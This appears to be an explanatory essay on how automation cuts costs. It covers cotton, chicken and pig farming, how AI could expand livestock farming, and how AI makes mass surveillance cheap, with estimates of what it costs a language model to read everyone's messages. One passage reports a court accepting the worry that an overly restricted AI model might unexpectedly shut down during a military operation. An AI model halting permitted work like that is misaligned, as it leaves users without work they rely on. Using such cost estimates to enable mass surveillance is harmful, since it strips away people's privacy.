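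Economists disagree about whether machines displaced cotton pickers or better jobs drew them away. An earlier study by Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21 per cent to machines. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, argues that farms in the Mississippi Delta region mechanised after their workers had left. Grove and Heinicke conclude that a fall in growers' demand for labour, caused by machines and by government programmes that cut cotton acreage, mattered more than better jobs elsewhere. Real pay per hundred pounds picked fell by 31 per cent, which supports their conclusion, because growers would have had to pay the remaining pickers more if workers had mainly been leaving for better jobs.

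Mechanisation also changed what landowners wanted from politics. According to research by Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, cited by Grove and Heinicke, the South's rural elite blocked a federal welfare state while they wanted cheap field workers, and dropped their opposition once machines had replaced those workers. The federal government subsidised the mechanisation of cotton, but petitions for retraining and relocation aid for displaced workers failed.

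The two machines suggest that automation can expand coerced labour when it takes over a neighbouring step, and can shrink it when it takes over the coerced work itself. Automating the coerced work shrinks that labour only if the machine saves labour faster than output grows. Better seed quadrupled what one person could pick in a day, yet planters wanted more pickers because demand for cotton grew even faster. Slavery can also end before such a machine arrives. War and law ended American slavery while people still picked all the cotton by hand. The same pattern is relevant to scam compounds, where criminals force trafficked people to type messages that AI can now write.

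### Chicken

Some of the labour that cotton farming no longer needed moved into raising chickens. *Vertical Coordination in the Pork and Broiler Industries*, a report from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, describes the shift. Five southern states raised 27 per cent of the country's broilers (chickens bred for meat) in 1950 and 60 per cent in 1965. Feed companies signed contracts with farmers who had few other prospects and often knew such arrangements from sharecropping. In 1961, raising broilers cost about 15 per cent less in the Southeast than on the Delmarva Peninsula further north.

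Before the 1930s, chicken meat was mostly a by-product of egg production. Chicken output grew by 5.6 per cent a year from 1960 to 1995, an almost sevenfold increase, according to MacDonald's *Technology, Organization, and Financial Performance in U.S. Broiler Production*. The number of broilers slaughtered each year rose from 1.5 billion in 1960 to 7.8 billion in 1998, and the average bird became about 45 per cent heavier.

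Chicken also became much cheaper relative to beef, probably falling from about half the price of beef in 1960 to about a third in 1997. The USDA Economic Research Service's history of poultry slaughter reports a steeper fall, to about a sixth by 1977. That figure is doubtful because the beef price in the underlying series nearly triples between 1967 and 1972 and then drops by 41 per cent between 1987 and 1992, which looks like an error in the middle years. The ratios for 1960 and 1997, which fall outside those years, are 0.51 and 0.36. After inflation, the price of a whole chicken fell by 55 per cent between 1960 and 1997.

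Labour saving explains only some of the growth in broiler production. Automatic feeders, bigger houses and faster-growing birds cut the farm work needed to produce 100 pounds of broilers from about 5.1 hours in the late 1940s to about 0.1 hours by the late 1970s. There was then almost no labour left to save, yet the number of birds slaughtered more than doubled over the next twenty years.

Feed has been the larger cost, at 70 to 75 per cent of the expense of growing a chick to slaughter weight. By 1990 a ton of feed produced 43 per cent more meat than in 1955, so each pound of chicken needed 30 per cent less feed. At that cost share, the improvement alone cuts the cost of growing a bird by more than a fifth. Nutritionists contributed to the gain by developing richer rations, and breeders by selecting for meat rather than eggs, encouraged by a supermarket chain's annual "Chicken-of-Tomorrow"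 contest. The USDA figures do not separate the two contributions.

Disease control made the other savings possible. Antibiotics promoted growth and allowed farmers to keep large flocks in confinement. From about 1950, farmers could also put medicines in the feed and vaccines in the drinking water, so one person could treat a whole flock at once. Giving disease control a separate percentage makes little sense, because large automated sheds would not have saved money if the birds in them were sick.

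Contracts spread these methods quickly. In 1950 about 95 per cent of broiler producers were independent; by 1955 independents accounted for only 10 per cent of output. Under a typical contract, the company supplied chicks, feed and medicine and took on the price risk, while the farmer supplied the shed and the work. This meant that even farmers who could not have financed a modern operation themselves could run one.

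Rising incomes probably increased demand for chicken, but they cannot be the main explanation. Americans were much richer in 1999 than in 1960, yet they ate about 65 pounds of beef per person in both years, while chicken rose from 28 pounds to 79. Chicken also sold better because it became more convenient. Companies sold more cut and deboned meat, and whole birds fell from 85 per cent of production in 1963 to 13 per cent in 1997. McDonald's launched its nuggets nationwide in 1983 and became the world's second-largest seller of chicken within a year. Marketers also promoted chicken as lower in saturated fat than beef, and by 1997 exports took 17 per cent of production.

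If the 55 per cent fall in the real price had caused the whole rise in consumption per head from 1960 to 1997, the price elasticity of demand would have been about 1.2. The true figure was probably lower, because new products, health advice and rising incomes also increased demand. MacDonald finds that output grew about half as fast from 1995 to 2008 as it had before, and fell in 2009, as growth in population, consumption per head and exports slowed.

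### Pigs

Pig farming went through a similar change about forty years later. *U.S. Hog Production* (Davis, Dimitri and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labour needed for 100 pounds of weight gain fell from 1.2 hours in 1992 to 0.2 hours in 2015. The real cost of that gain, excluding the purchase of young pigs, fell 59 per cent, from $131 to $53 in 2015 dollars. Lower feed costs account for roughly $30 of the $78 saving, and the hour of labour saved accounts for another $15 at an illustrative wage of $15 an hour. The rest came from lower spending per pound of pork on buildings, energy and other inputs, much of it through larger farms. The average farm sold or moved on 945 pigs in 1992 and 8,721 in 2015.

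Yet the number of pigs on American farms changed little for years. Earlier USDA research cited by Davis and colleagues describes stable herds on fewer farms, and their own figures show only an 18 per cent rise between 1997 and 2017. That count understates the growth in production because it includes only the animals alive on one day. A pig reaches slaughter weight in about six months, so the number slaughtered each year can rise while the count stays flat if sows have larger litters or pigs grow faster, and breeders achieved both. The average slaughter weight also rose from 256 to 289 pounds. Combined with the 18 per cent rise in numbers, this increased the herd's total weight by about a third.

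Most of the extra pork went abroad. The amount available to American consumers stayed roughly flat for three decades, while exports rose from 420 million pounds in 1992 to 7.3 billion in 2020. At about 210 pounds per carcass, the 2020 exports came from about 35 million pigs. Exports were unusually high that year because African swine fever had devastated China's herds, but they had been rising since long before the outbreak. Most of the expansion doesn't show up in American pork consumption or in the herd count.

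Broiler output grew much more than pig output, even though the cost savings were similar. Real broiler costs fell by 65 per cent in the two decades after the Second World War, not much more than the later fall for pigs. Broiler output rose fivefold between 1946 and 1957, while the weight of the pig herd rose by about a third over two decades of cheaper farming. Given the fall in farm costs from 1998 to 2015, that increase implies an elasticity of about 0.5. This is only loosely comparable with chicken's 1.2, because the pig figure uses farm costs, and the costs of slaughter, packing and retailing did not fall as far.

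Demand explains most of the gap. Before 1950 Americans ate only about a third as much poultry as pork, so chicken had far more room to grow. It could replace beef at dinner and in fast food, and companies kept inventing new ways to sell it. Pork was already a staple, and cheaper farming barely changed how much of it Americans ate. Regulation also limited pig farming in some places. In 1998 North Carolina stopped pig farms from opening or expanding, which helped push growth towards the western states.

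### What animals, neighbours and shoppers got

Each farm animal now receives little human attention. A 3.4-pound chicken took about ten minutes of farm work over its life in the late 1940s, while a slightly heavier bird took about 14 seconds in the late 1970s. For a pig, the time fell from about three hours in 1992 to about 35 minutes in 2015. Fourteen seconds is too short to both feed a bird and check it for injury, although precision livestock farming, which monitors animals with sensors and cameras, may restore some of that attention.

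Conditions do not always worsen when animals get less attention. Modern broiler houses have automatic ventilation and cooling, and some pig breeders now select for less ear biting and aggression. But birds bred for fast growth and large breasts are prone to lameness and heart trouble, and disease can spread quickly through crowded herds. A virus outbreak in 2013 and 2014 killed more than 8 million American pigs. One slaughter pig weighs as much as about sixty chickens, so the choice of meat also affects how many animals live in these conditions.

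Larger farms also produce more manure in one place. It is useful fertiliser when there is enough cropland nearby, but rain can wash the surplus into rivers. In 2015 the average pig farm in North Carolina spread its manure on 55 acres, compared with 167 acres in Iowa and Minnesota, where farmers grow more crops. North Carolina made its restrictions permanent in 2007 and now requires new or expanded farms to meet performance standards. Some of the growth moved west, so the restrictions probably reduced the national total by less than the state's. Poultry farmers sold 33 per cent of their waste in 2011, up from 22 per cent in 2006, as commercial fertiliser became more expensive.

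From the 1970s until 2017, pig farmers used low doses of antibiotics to make their animals grow faster. Federal rules then banned this use for drugs that matter in human medicine, though farmers can still give them to treat and prevent disease. The ban came long after antibiotics had helped make large confined herds and flocks practical, and it did not reverse the growth in farm size.

Shoppers gained a great deal from cheaper chicken. In 1997 dollars, the price of a pound of whole chicken fell from about $2.23 in 1960 to $1.00 in 1997. That drop saves $34 a year on the 28 pounds a person ate in 1960, or $89 on the 73 pounds a person ate in 1997. The true gain is between the two, because people would have bought less at the higher price. Pork buyers benefited less steadily. Retail pork prices kept rising and falling with the market while farms became more productive, and much of the additional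 meat went to Mexico, Japan, China and Canada.

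## How much further could AI expand intensive livestock farming?

Pig and chicken farms have already shed most of their labour, so replacing the remaining workers would cut costs only a little. AI could save more on feed, the largest expense on both kinds of farm, and in slaughterhouses, which still employ many people.

### What precision livestock farming does today

Farmers already use precision livestock farming to feed and weigh animals and to spot illness. Automatic feeders can recognise a pig by its ear tag and adjust its ration. Cameras estimate an animal's weight from its shape, so farmers don't have to catch it and put it on a scale. Collars record how long dairy cows chew and rest, and a sudden change can reveal illness before a farmer would notice it. Developers are testing robots that patrol chicken sheds and use heat sensors to find dead birds. Lewis Bollard, writing as the farm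 animal welfare officer of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes other examples, including IBM's Pig Scale, which helps farmers send pigs to slaughter at the most profitable weight, and Smartguard, which prompts a sow to move when she is about to crush a piglet.

Adoption figures depend heavily on what counts as a tool. *The state of digitalisation in EU agriculture* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, surveyed 1,444 farms in nine countries. According to EU Reporter's *New study highlights state of play in digitalization in EU agriculture* (2025), 83 per cent of the farmers used at least one livestock-specific tool. But the survey also found that expensive technologies were less common and farmers still collected most data by hand or with basic software.

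American figures are lower. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that 27 per cent of farms used precision methods for crops or livestock in 2023. Informa Markets, summarising research by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), describes use in livestock as low, though 19 per cent of large milk-producing farms had milking robots. Adoption can also fall. CropWatch's *Technology Use on Nebraska Farms in 2025* (2025) reports that the share of Nebraska farms using precision methods for crops or livestock dropped from 55 per cent in 2023 to 41 per cent in 2025.

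There is less evidence on what the equipment achieves. In a study of dairy robots and sensors, the USDA Economic Research Service notes that little earlier work had measured their effect on American farmers' net returns. Bollard mentions a shrimp producer that increased output per acre by 50 per cent with a Microsoft system, and presumes it did so by crowding the shrimp more closely. That figure does not measure how much the cost per shrimp fell.

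### How much farm labour is left to save

American pig farms needed 0.2 hours of work for 100 pounds of weight gain in 2015. At an assumed $15 an hour, that work cost $3, or about 6 per cent of the $53 production cost. *The U.S. Hog Industry* (Gillespie, Raff and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured labour cost of $3.89 for 2020, including the value of the farm family's unpaid work. That was 5 per cent of total cost, or 7 per cent excluding the cost of young pigs bought from other farms. The higher share is the better guide, because the price of a young pig already includes the labour of the farm that bred it.

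Farming accounts for 23 per cent of the shop price of US pork. Protein Report's *U.S. pork net farm value*, which republishes USDA data, puts the farm's part of a pound of pork at 115.3 cents in May 2026, and the companion series, *U.S. pork retail value*, gives a shop price of 494.1 cents. If AI did all the farm work for free and shoppers received the whole saving, the price of pork would fall by 1.3 to 1.7 per cent, or 6 to 9 cents a pound.

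How much more people would buy depends on the price elasticity of demand. Roche, Comstock and Ecker (2025), in *The Future of Food Demand*, pooled more than 13,000 estimates of how food demand responds to prices and incomes, and found a price elasticity of 0.69 for animal foods as a group and 0.86 to 0.97 for individual meats. The individual figures are higher because some people switch from beef or chicken when only pork gets cheaper. With elasticities from 0.69 to 0.97, pork consumption would rise by 0.9 to 1.7 per cent.

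American plants slaughtered 129.7 million pigs in 2024, so the same small percentage rise in slaughter would add between 1.2 and 2.2 million pigs a year.

Even this estimate is too high, because it assumes that equipment is free and that shoppers receive the whole saving. Between December 2023 and July 2025, the farm value of a pound of pork rose by 54 cents, but the shop price rose by only 19 cents. By January 2026, the farm value had fallen by 30 cents and the shop price by only 6 cents. Competition may lead sellers to pass on more of a lasting saving, but this would probably take some time.

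Labour made up about 10 per cent of total cost on farms with fewer than 2,000 pigs, but about 4 per cent on those with 10,000 or more, so small farms have more to gain from automation in principle. But they have fewer animals over which to spread the cost of equipment, which helps explain why the Joint Research Centre found higher adoption on larger farms.

American pork output could grow by more than American consumption, because the country exported nearly 26 per cent of its pork in 2024, according to AgriNews (2025). If farms automated in the United States but not elsewhere, American producers could win customers from foreign competitors. Some of those sales would replace pork from other countries, so the number of pigs would grow by less worldwide than in the United States.

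### Savings on feed and deaths

Feed is 58 per cent of the cost of raising pigs, again excluding bought-in animals. A 10 per cent saving on feed would therefore save about as much as removing all the labour.

The difference is larger for chickens. Van Horne (2018), in *Competitiveness of the EU poultry meat sector, base year 2017*, estimates that feed makes up 68 per cent of the cost of raising a chicken in the United States and labour only 3 per cent. In the European Union, the figures are 61 and 4 per cent. On an American chicken farm, saving just over 4 per cent of the feed would save as much money as eliminating all labour.

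National averages give a rough idea of how much feed better management could save. Dutch farms used 1.58 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of live chicken, while Hungarian farms, whose birds were almost the same size, used 1.63. Hungarian farms would save about 3 per cent of their feed by matching the Dutch average. Individual farms probably differ more than national averages do, so the worst-managed ones could save more.

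Breeding could eventually save more than management. Between 1955 and 1990, the feed needed for a pound of American chicken fell by about 1 per cent a year. If AI doubled that rate for ten years, farms would then use roughly 10 per cent less feed per pound than they otherwise would, which would lower the farm cost of an American chicken by about 7 per cent. Assuming the farm accounts for 40 per cent of the shop price, the shop price would fall by 2.7 per cent and consumption would rise by 2 to 3 per cent.

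Preventing deaths saves money too, because a farm has already paid for the chick and its feed. Suppose that 5 in every 100 chicks die before slaughter, and that the farm has by then spent half as much on each as it spends on a full-grown bird. Halving the deaths would cut the cost of each surviving bird by about 1.3 per cent.

It could also reduce the number of chickens hatched. To deliver 1,000 birds for slaughter, the farm would need 1,026 chicks instead of 1,053, or 2.6 per cent fewer. Even if shoppers received the entire saving, they would buy only about 1.3 per cent more chicken. Slightly more birds would reach slaughter, but fewer would hatch and far fewer would die in the shed.

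### Between the farm and the shop

Slaughterhouses and meat processors use much more labour than chicken farms. Van Horne counts 14.4 workers in slaughter and processing for every 1,000 tonnes of EU chicken, compared with 4.4 on farms. In the Netherlands, slaughter cost 33 euro cents per kilogram of carcass, and labour made up 35 per cent of that. Together, farm and slaughterhouse labour came to about 11 per cent of the cost of a whole carcass.

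Cutting and deboning add further labour costs. Van Horne estimates that further processing raises the value of EU poultry meat by about 30 per cent. If labour made up the same 35 per cent of this added value, labour from the farm to the finished product would be about 17 per cent of the total. To replace the workers who cut and debone, a robot would have to handle carcasses of different sizes and shapes without wasting meat.

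Slaughter capacity can also limit how much meat reaches the market. When COVID-19 closed American slaughter plants in 2020, nearly 6 per cent of pig farms killed animals they could not sell. Plants also struggle to keep staff because the work is cold, repetitive and dangerous. Where a shortage of workers limits a plant's output, a robot could increase production even if it cost as much as the people it replaced. But staffing problems have not stopped long-run growth. Gillespie and colleagues report that the number of pigs slaughtered rose by 57 per cent between 1982 and 2024.

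Transport, packing and retailing offer further savings. The table compares possible savings for pork, assuming that shoppers receive all of them.

| Change | Fall in farm cost | Fall in shop price | Rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces all farm labour for free | 6–7% | 1.3–1.7% | 0.9–1.7% |
| Pigs need 10% less feed | 6% | 1.3% | 0.9–1.3% |
| Pigs need 30% less feed | 17% | 4% | 3–4% |
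| Costs after the farm fall by 10% | None | 7.7% | 6–8% |

A modest cut in costs after the pigs leave the farm would therefore increase pork sales more than fully automating the farm. The last row probably overstates the effect, because the elasticities assume that other prices stay the same, but cheaper warehouses and supermarkets would also lower the price of beans and bread.

### Would cheaper meat mean more suffering?

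Many animal advocates expect AI to increase total suffering even if it makes each animal slightly better off. Farms buy the technology mainly to cut costs, and lower costs lead to more sales and more animals. The suffering of the additional animals could outweigh the small improvement for each one.

The calculation supports the argument that AI could expand intensive livestock farming, but it does not point to a dramatic increase. Chicken farming expanded greatly after a much larger fall in price. If automating farm labour raised the number of pigs by 1.7 per cent, a fall of about 1.7 per cent in average suffering per pig would cancel the effect on total suffering. Changes in how each animal is treated therefore matter more than the extra sales.

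Some sceptics argue that AI can improve little in livestock farming because animals still need time to grow and energy to stay alive. The figures broadly support this view, since even a 30 per cent feed saving raises pork consumption by only 3 to 4 per cent. But these limits on output do not protect the animals. Bollard warns that computer analysis of birds' traits could help breeders produce chickens that grow even faster than their bodies can support.

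Feed and land are also finite, though this probably won't stop growth in rich countries. If pigs needed 10 per cent less feed and people ate about 1 per cent more pork, their total feed use would fall by about 9 per cent. The extra demand would offset some of the savings, but not enough to cause a Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use. Crop prices can matter more than farm technology. In 2017, chicken feed cost 23 per cent less in the United States than in the EU, a larger difference than the feed savings AI seems likely to bring soon.

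The strongest argument that AI could help animals on existing farms is that it could improve disease detection. Cameras and microphones can monitor tens of thousands of chickens continuously, which no worker can do. But farms may use the extra control over disease to keep more animals in each shed, as they did with antibiotics.

For pigs, the financial gain from crowding looks modest. Buildings, equipment and breeding stock account for about 18 per cent of production cost. If a farm could spread all of that cost over 10 per cent more pigs, its cost per pig would fall by about 1.6 per cent and the shop price by 0.4 per cent. A rule against using monitoring to increase crowding would therefore cost shoppers very little, though a farm with thin profits might still resist it.

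Inspectors could use the same tools. Bollard describes AI4Animals, which monitors the treatment of animals in Dutch slaughterhouses in real time. Labour is most of the cost of watching video, so AI could cut the cost of inspection by a much larger percentage than it cuts the cost of meat. But inspectors need access to the recordings and the power to act on them. The Joint Research Centre found that farmers are selective about sharing data because they worry about privacy, security and control.

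Bollard doubts that the industry will pay for better welfare voluntarily. It quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, but largely ignored technology that could spare male chicks by identifying their sex in the egg. Buyers can sometimes change this. By 2017, slower-growing chickens kept at slightly lower densities made up 30 to 35 per cent of Dutch production and dominated fresh chicken in supermarkets.

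Savings from AI could also help pay for higher standards. Van Horne estimates that EU rules on the environment, food safety and animal welfare added 6.1 per cent to the cost of raising chickens. Eliminating all farm labour costs would offset about two-thirds of that increase. Governments would still have to deal with imports, since Brazilian chicken breast could already compete in the EU despite a substantial import levy.

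### Alternatives to meat

AI might also reduce the number of farmed animals by improving the alternatives to them. Companies such as NotCo use it to search for combinations of plant ingredients that match the taste and texture of animal products. Others hope to make cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, cheap enough to sell widely.

Bollard thinks AI has more room to improve meat alternatives than to improve animals, because developers can design the alternatives from individual ingredients or cells. The cost figures also support this view. Farms have little labour left to save, whereas alternatives still need a lot of research, testing and process design, which AI can help with. If alternatives took 2 per cent of pork sales, they would offset all the extra demand from automated farm labour.

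But people may not switch to alternative proteins even if they become cheaper. Some people prefer meat from an animal, and cheaper factories and transport would also help conventional producers. Bollard also points out that AI works best with large amounts of data, which are scarce for alternative proteins and often protected by patents and trade secrets. He suspects that some companies have used AI more to impress investors than to improve their food.

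### Demand in poorer countries

In countries where people now eat little meat, rising incomes are likely to expand livestock farming much more than farm automation will. Roche and colleagues find that a 1 per cent rise in income increases demand for animal foods by about 1.35 per cent in Africa, compared with 0.69 per cent in Europe. They find no significant link between a country's income and how strongly its people respond to food prices.

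One projection has world consumption of animal foods, including milk and eggs, growing from 1,259 million tonnes in 2021 to 2,266 million in 2050. This 80 per cent rise comes from population and income growth, with prices held constant. It allows for extra income raising consumption by less as societies age and grow richer. Without that adjustment, the 2050 figure would be 2,538 million tonnes.

Replacing farm workers would add little to this growth, because wages are low in many of these countries. Labour made up only 1.5 per cent of the cost of raising a chicken in Thailand in 2017. If AI raised African incomes by 10 per cent, demand for animal foods there would grow by about 14 per cent, roughly eight times the highest estimate for automating American pig farms. It is far from certain that AI will raise incomes there by that much. Much of the extra food would improve the diets of people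 who now get too little protein.

Roche and colleagues find that, among animal foods, demand for poultry and dairy rises most with income and demand for pork rises least. Because chickens are much smaller than pigs, the number of animals farmed could grow faster than the tonnage produced.

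## What happens to surveillance when watching people no longer takes staff?

Manual surveillance is nearly all labour, whereas modern farms have little labour left to save. When five cars follow a suspect through a city, the people in the cars account for about 90 per cent of the running cost. Machines have already taken over much of the tracking, and AI can now do much of the reading and listening that people used to do afterwards.

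### The Stasi

In 1989 the Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, or one for every 176 people. It also had around 189,000 informers, or one for every 85 people, according to a count by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs reported in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). The previous estimate was 174,000 informers.

Even with 91,000 employees, the Stasi could not follow many people. Covertly following one person around the clock takes about five people at a time, or 840 hours of work a week. If each officer works 50 hours, one target needs about 17 officers. If all 91,000 employees had done nothing else, they could have followed about 5,400 people, or one East German in 3,000. In practice, many of them opened letters, guarded buildings or kept files.

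Informers helped fill the gap because they already worked, worshipped or lived alongside the people they reported on. They took up far less of the Stasi's time than a surveillance team did, but an officer still had to recruit them, meet them and write up what they said. The network took decades to build. In the region around Frankfurt an der Oder, the number of informers rose from 533 in 1952 to 2,986 in 1965 and peaked at 4,977 in 1985.

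### The cost of following a car

In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what the same tracking would have cost by other methods. They assumed that federal agents were following the car secretly and continuously through urban and suburban streets. An FBI agent's pay and benefits came to $130,962 a year for 2,600 hours of work, or about $50 an hour. They added running costs such as fuel and subscription fees, but left out equipment because an agency can reuse it in other cases.

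| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04–$4.17 | $30–$2,800 |

The beeper, a radio transmitter that police used in the 1980s, saved much less than GPS because two agents still had to drive within a few miles of it. With GPS, agents only have to install and remove the device, which takes four hours of paid work, compared with 3,360 hours for the five-car team. Labour still makes up $200 of the $240 cost of GPS tracking. Phone tracking removes those four hours, leaving only the phone company's fee. The cheapest company charged $30 a month in 2009.

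A police department with a fixed budget could track 770 cars by GPS for the price of following one suspect with five police cars. The ratio may be higher, since Bankston and Soltani assume one agent per car but note that police normally use two. But agents in a car can see whom the suspect meets and what they are carrying, while a GPS device only gives the car's location. Still, in a survey of more than seventy law enforcement agencies that Bankston and Soltani cite, 83 per cent used GPS to track suspects.

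### Expense as a protection for privacy

The legal scholar Harry Surden argued in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) that high costs can protect people just as a law can, and he called this protection a structural right. Legislators may never have made a rule against a practice because it was too expensive to be a problem. When a new technology removes the expense, people lose the protection without anyone voting to take it away. Surden advised policymakers to watch for such losses and make up for them with legal protection.

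Justice Samuel Alito made a similar argument in *Jones*, writing that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Tracking someone constantly for four weeks would have required a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense.

All nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. But the majority opinion relied on officers having physically attached a device to the car, so its reasoning gives no protection against phone tracking, which requires no such attachment. Alito and three other justices objected to the long monitoring itself, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who also joined the majority, agreed with them on this point. Alito wrote that four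 weeks was too long but did not set a limit.

Bankston and Soltani proposed that using a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The beeper passes this test because it was only about 2.6 times cheaper than following someone with five cars, while GPS fails by a wide margin. These results match how the Supreme Court had treated the two devices, and the test doesn't require judges to guess how much surveillance the public expects.

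One objection to the test is that it penalizes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome ordinary improvements and are concerned about sudden, large increases in power without new legal limits. They also admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A bigger weakness is that costs can fall in steps. Two successive techniques, each five times cheaper than the last, would both pass the test, even though together they make surveillance 25 times cheaper.

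### Cheap collection and cheap reading

The estimates for *Jones* cover the cost of collecting locations but not the cost of reviewing the data, which is small for one car's movements but very large for messages, phone calls and video. Phones and cameras made collection cheap years before review became cheap. A city with 10,000 cameras records 240,000 hours of video a day. Watching it all live would take more than 30,000 people working 50 hours a week, each watching one screen without a break. Most footage therefore went unwatched unless someone reported a crime.

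Older software helped with narrow tasks, such as finding a keyword or a number plate. AI models can also do work that used to need an analyst. Language models can summarise a conversation, identify who is close to whom and detect a plan that nobody states outright. Vision models can search video for a described person or event.

The saving is easy to estimate for text messages. Suppose someone sends and receives 100 messages a day, averaging 15 words each. That comes to 547,500 words a year. An analyst reading 250 words a minute would need 36.5 hours to read them, which would cost $1,825 at Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour.

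For a language model, the same messages come to about a million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), including names and times. If the model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which is in the range leading developers have charged for capable models, reading the messages costs $5 and writing a one-page report every week adds about $1. The total of $6 is about a three-hundredth of the cost of the analyst. Ten separate readings to catch mistakes would cost the agency about $60. Smaller models can cost less than a tenth as much.

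On the same assumptions, reading the messages of 16 million people, the population of East Germany, would take about 225,000 full-time analysts, more than twice the Stasi's staff. Doing the same work by machine would cost about $96 million a year. Most national governments could afford that, though the figure excludes the cost of obtaining the messages and checking the results.

The break-even threshold explains why the lower cost also changes whom it makes sense to watch. When reading a person's messages costs $1,825 a year, an agency needs some reason to suspect them first, but at $6 it can read everyone's messages and look for reasons afterwards. If courts applied Bankston and Soltani's test to reading as well as collection, a 300-fold drop in cost would easily fail it.

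### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence on what governments do with cheaper surveillance comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition, which automates identifying people in pictures. They combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies, drawn from a database of almost three million government contracts. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

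They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter. After a quarter with more unrest than usual, a prefecture's security agencies bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, or about 18 events, led to roughly 0.7 more contracts (a fifth of a standard deviation), compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases rose mainly in the quarter after the unrest and only slightly before it, which suggests that officials were reacting to events.

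Something else, such as a local economic shock, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather. On days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather, such as thunder and rain, affects whether there is also unrest in a given prefecture. Unrest that the weather helps explain is unlikely to share a hidden cause with police contracts. Using only this part of the unrest, they found a larger effect, of more than a third of a standard deviation.

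Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to test whether the technology works. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that usually encourages unrest should have less effect where the police have already bought a lot of the technology. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services. The result therefore probably doesn't just reflect a modern or well-run local government.

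The finding about cameras fits the difference between collecting and reading. More footage made little difference until software could identify the people in it.

These estimates have wide margins of error, and the main one for AI alone is only just statistically significant. The police also chose where to buy the technology, so places with a lot of it may differ in ways the tests missed. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

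Police departments also hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software had replaced some of the officers who watched the streets, but people still had to analyse its output. The contracts date from 2013 to 2019, before language models could do much of that desk work.

The purchases also helped the industry grow. The study looked at companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest. Within two years, they had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent, including some for commercial customers such as shops. They also became three times as likely to start exporting, though from a low base, since the study found only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies. One country's spending on surveillance can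 therefore make the technology better and easier to buy in others, including the weak democracies and autocracies that import it in years of unrest.

### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026, the use of AI for surveillance led to a public conflict between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic already supplied it with models for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

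In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), justified the surveillance exception on the grounds that AI makes it much easier to combine information about people. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and assembling them for everyone used to take too much work. AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life "automatically and at massive scale". Amodei argued that such surveillance, where legal, is legal only because the law has not caught up. But he supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

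In a dispute with Anthropic that put a $200 million contract at risk, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the Pentagon did not want to carry out mass surveillance of Americans (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. If the law permits the government to buy data and analyse it in bulk, a promise to stay within the law does not rule out mass surveillance. But a military that depends on a supplier's software has reason to worry if the supplier can decide which legal operations to support.

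Talks failed at the end of February. As Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk to national security. According to Amodei, the government had never given this label to an American company before.

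The courts have so far disagreed. Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck it down under one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic asked for a review in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects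 the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

A supplier's refusal works somewhat like a refusal by staff, who can leak or quit when they object to an order. But a government needs thousands of officers and only one willing supplier. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider if it chose to. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans, a concern that applies to any company's models.

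### Surveillance at work

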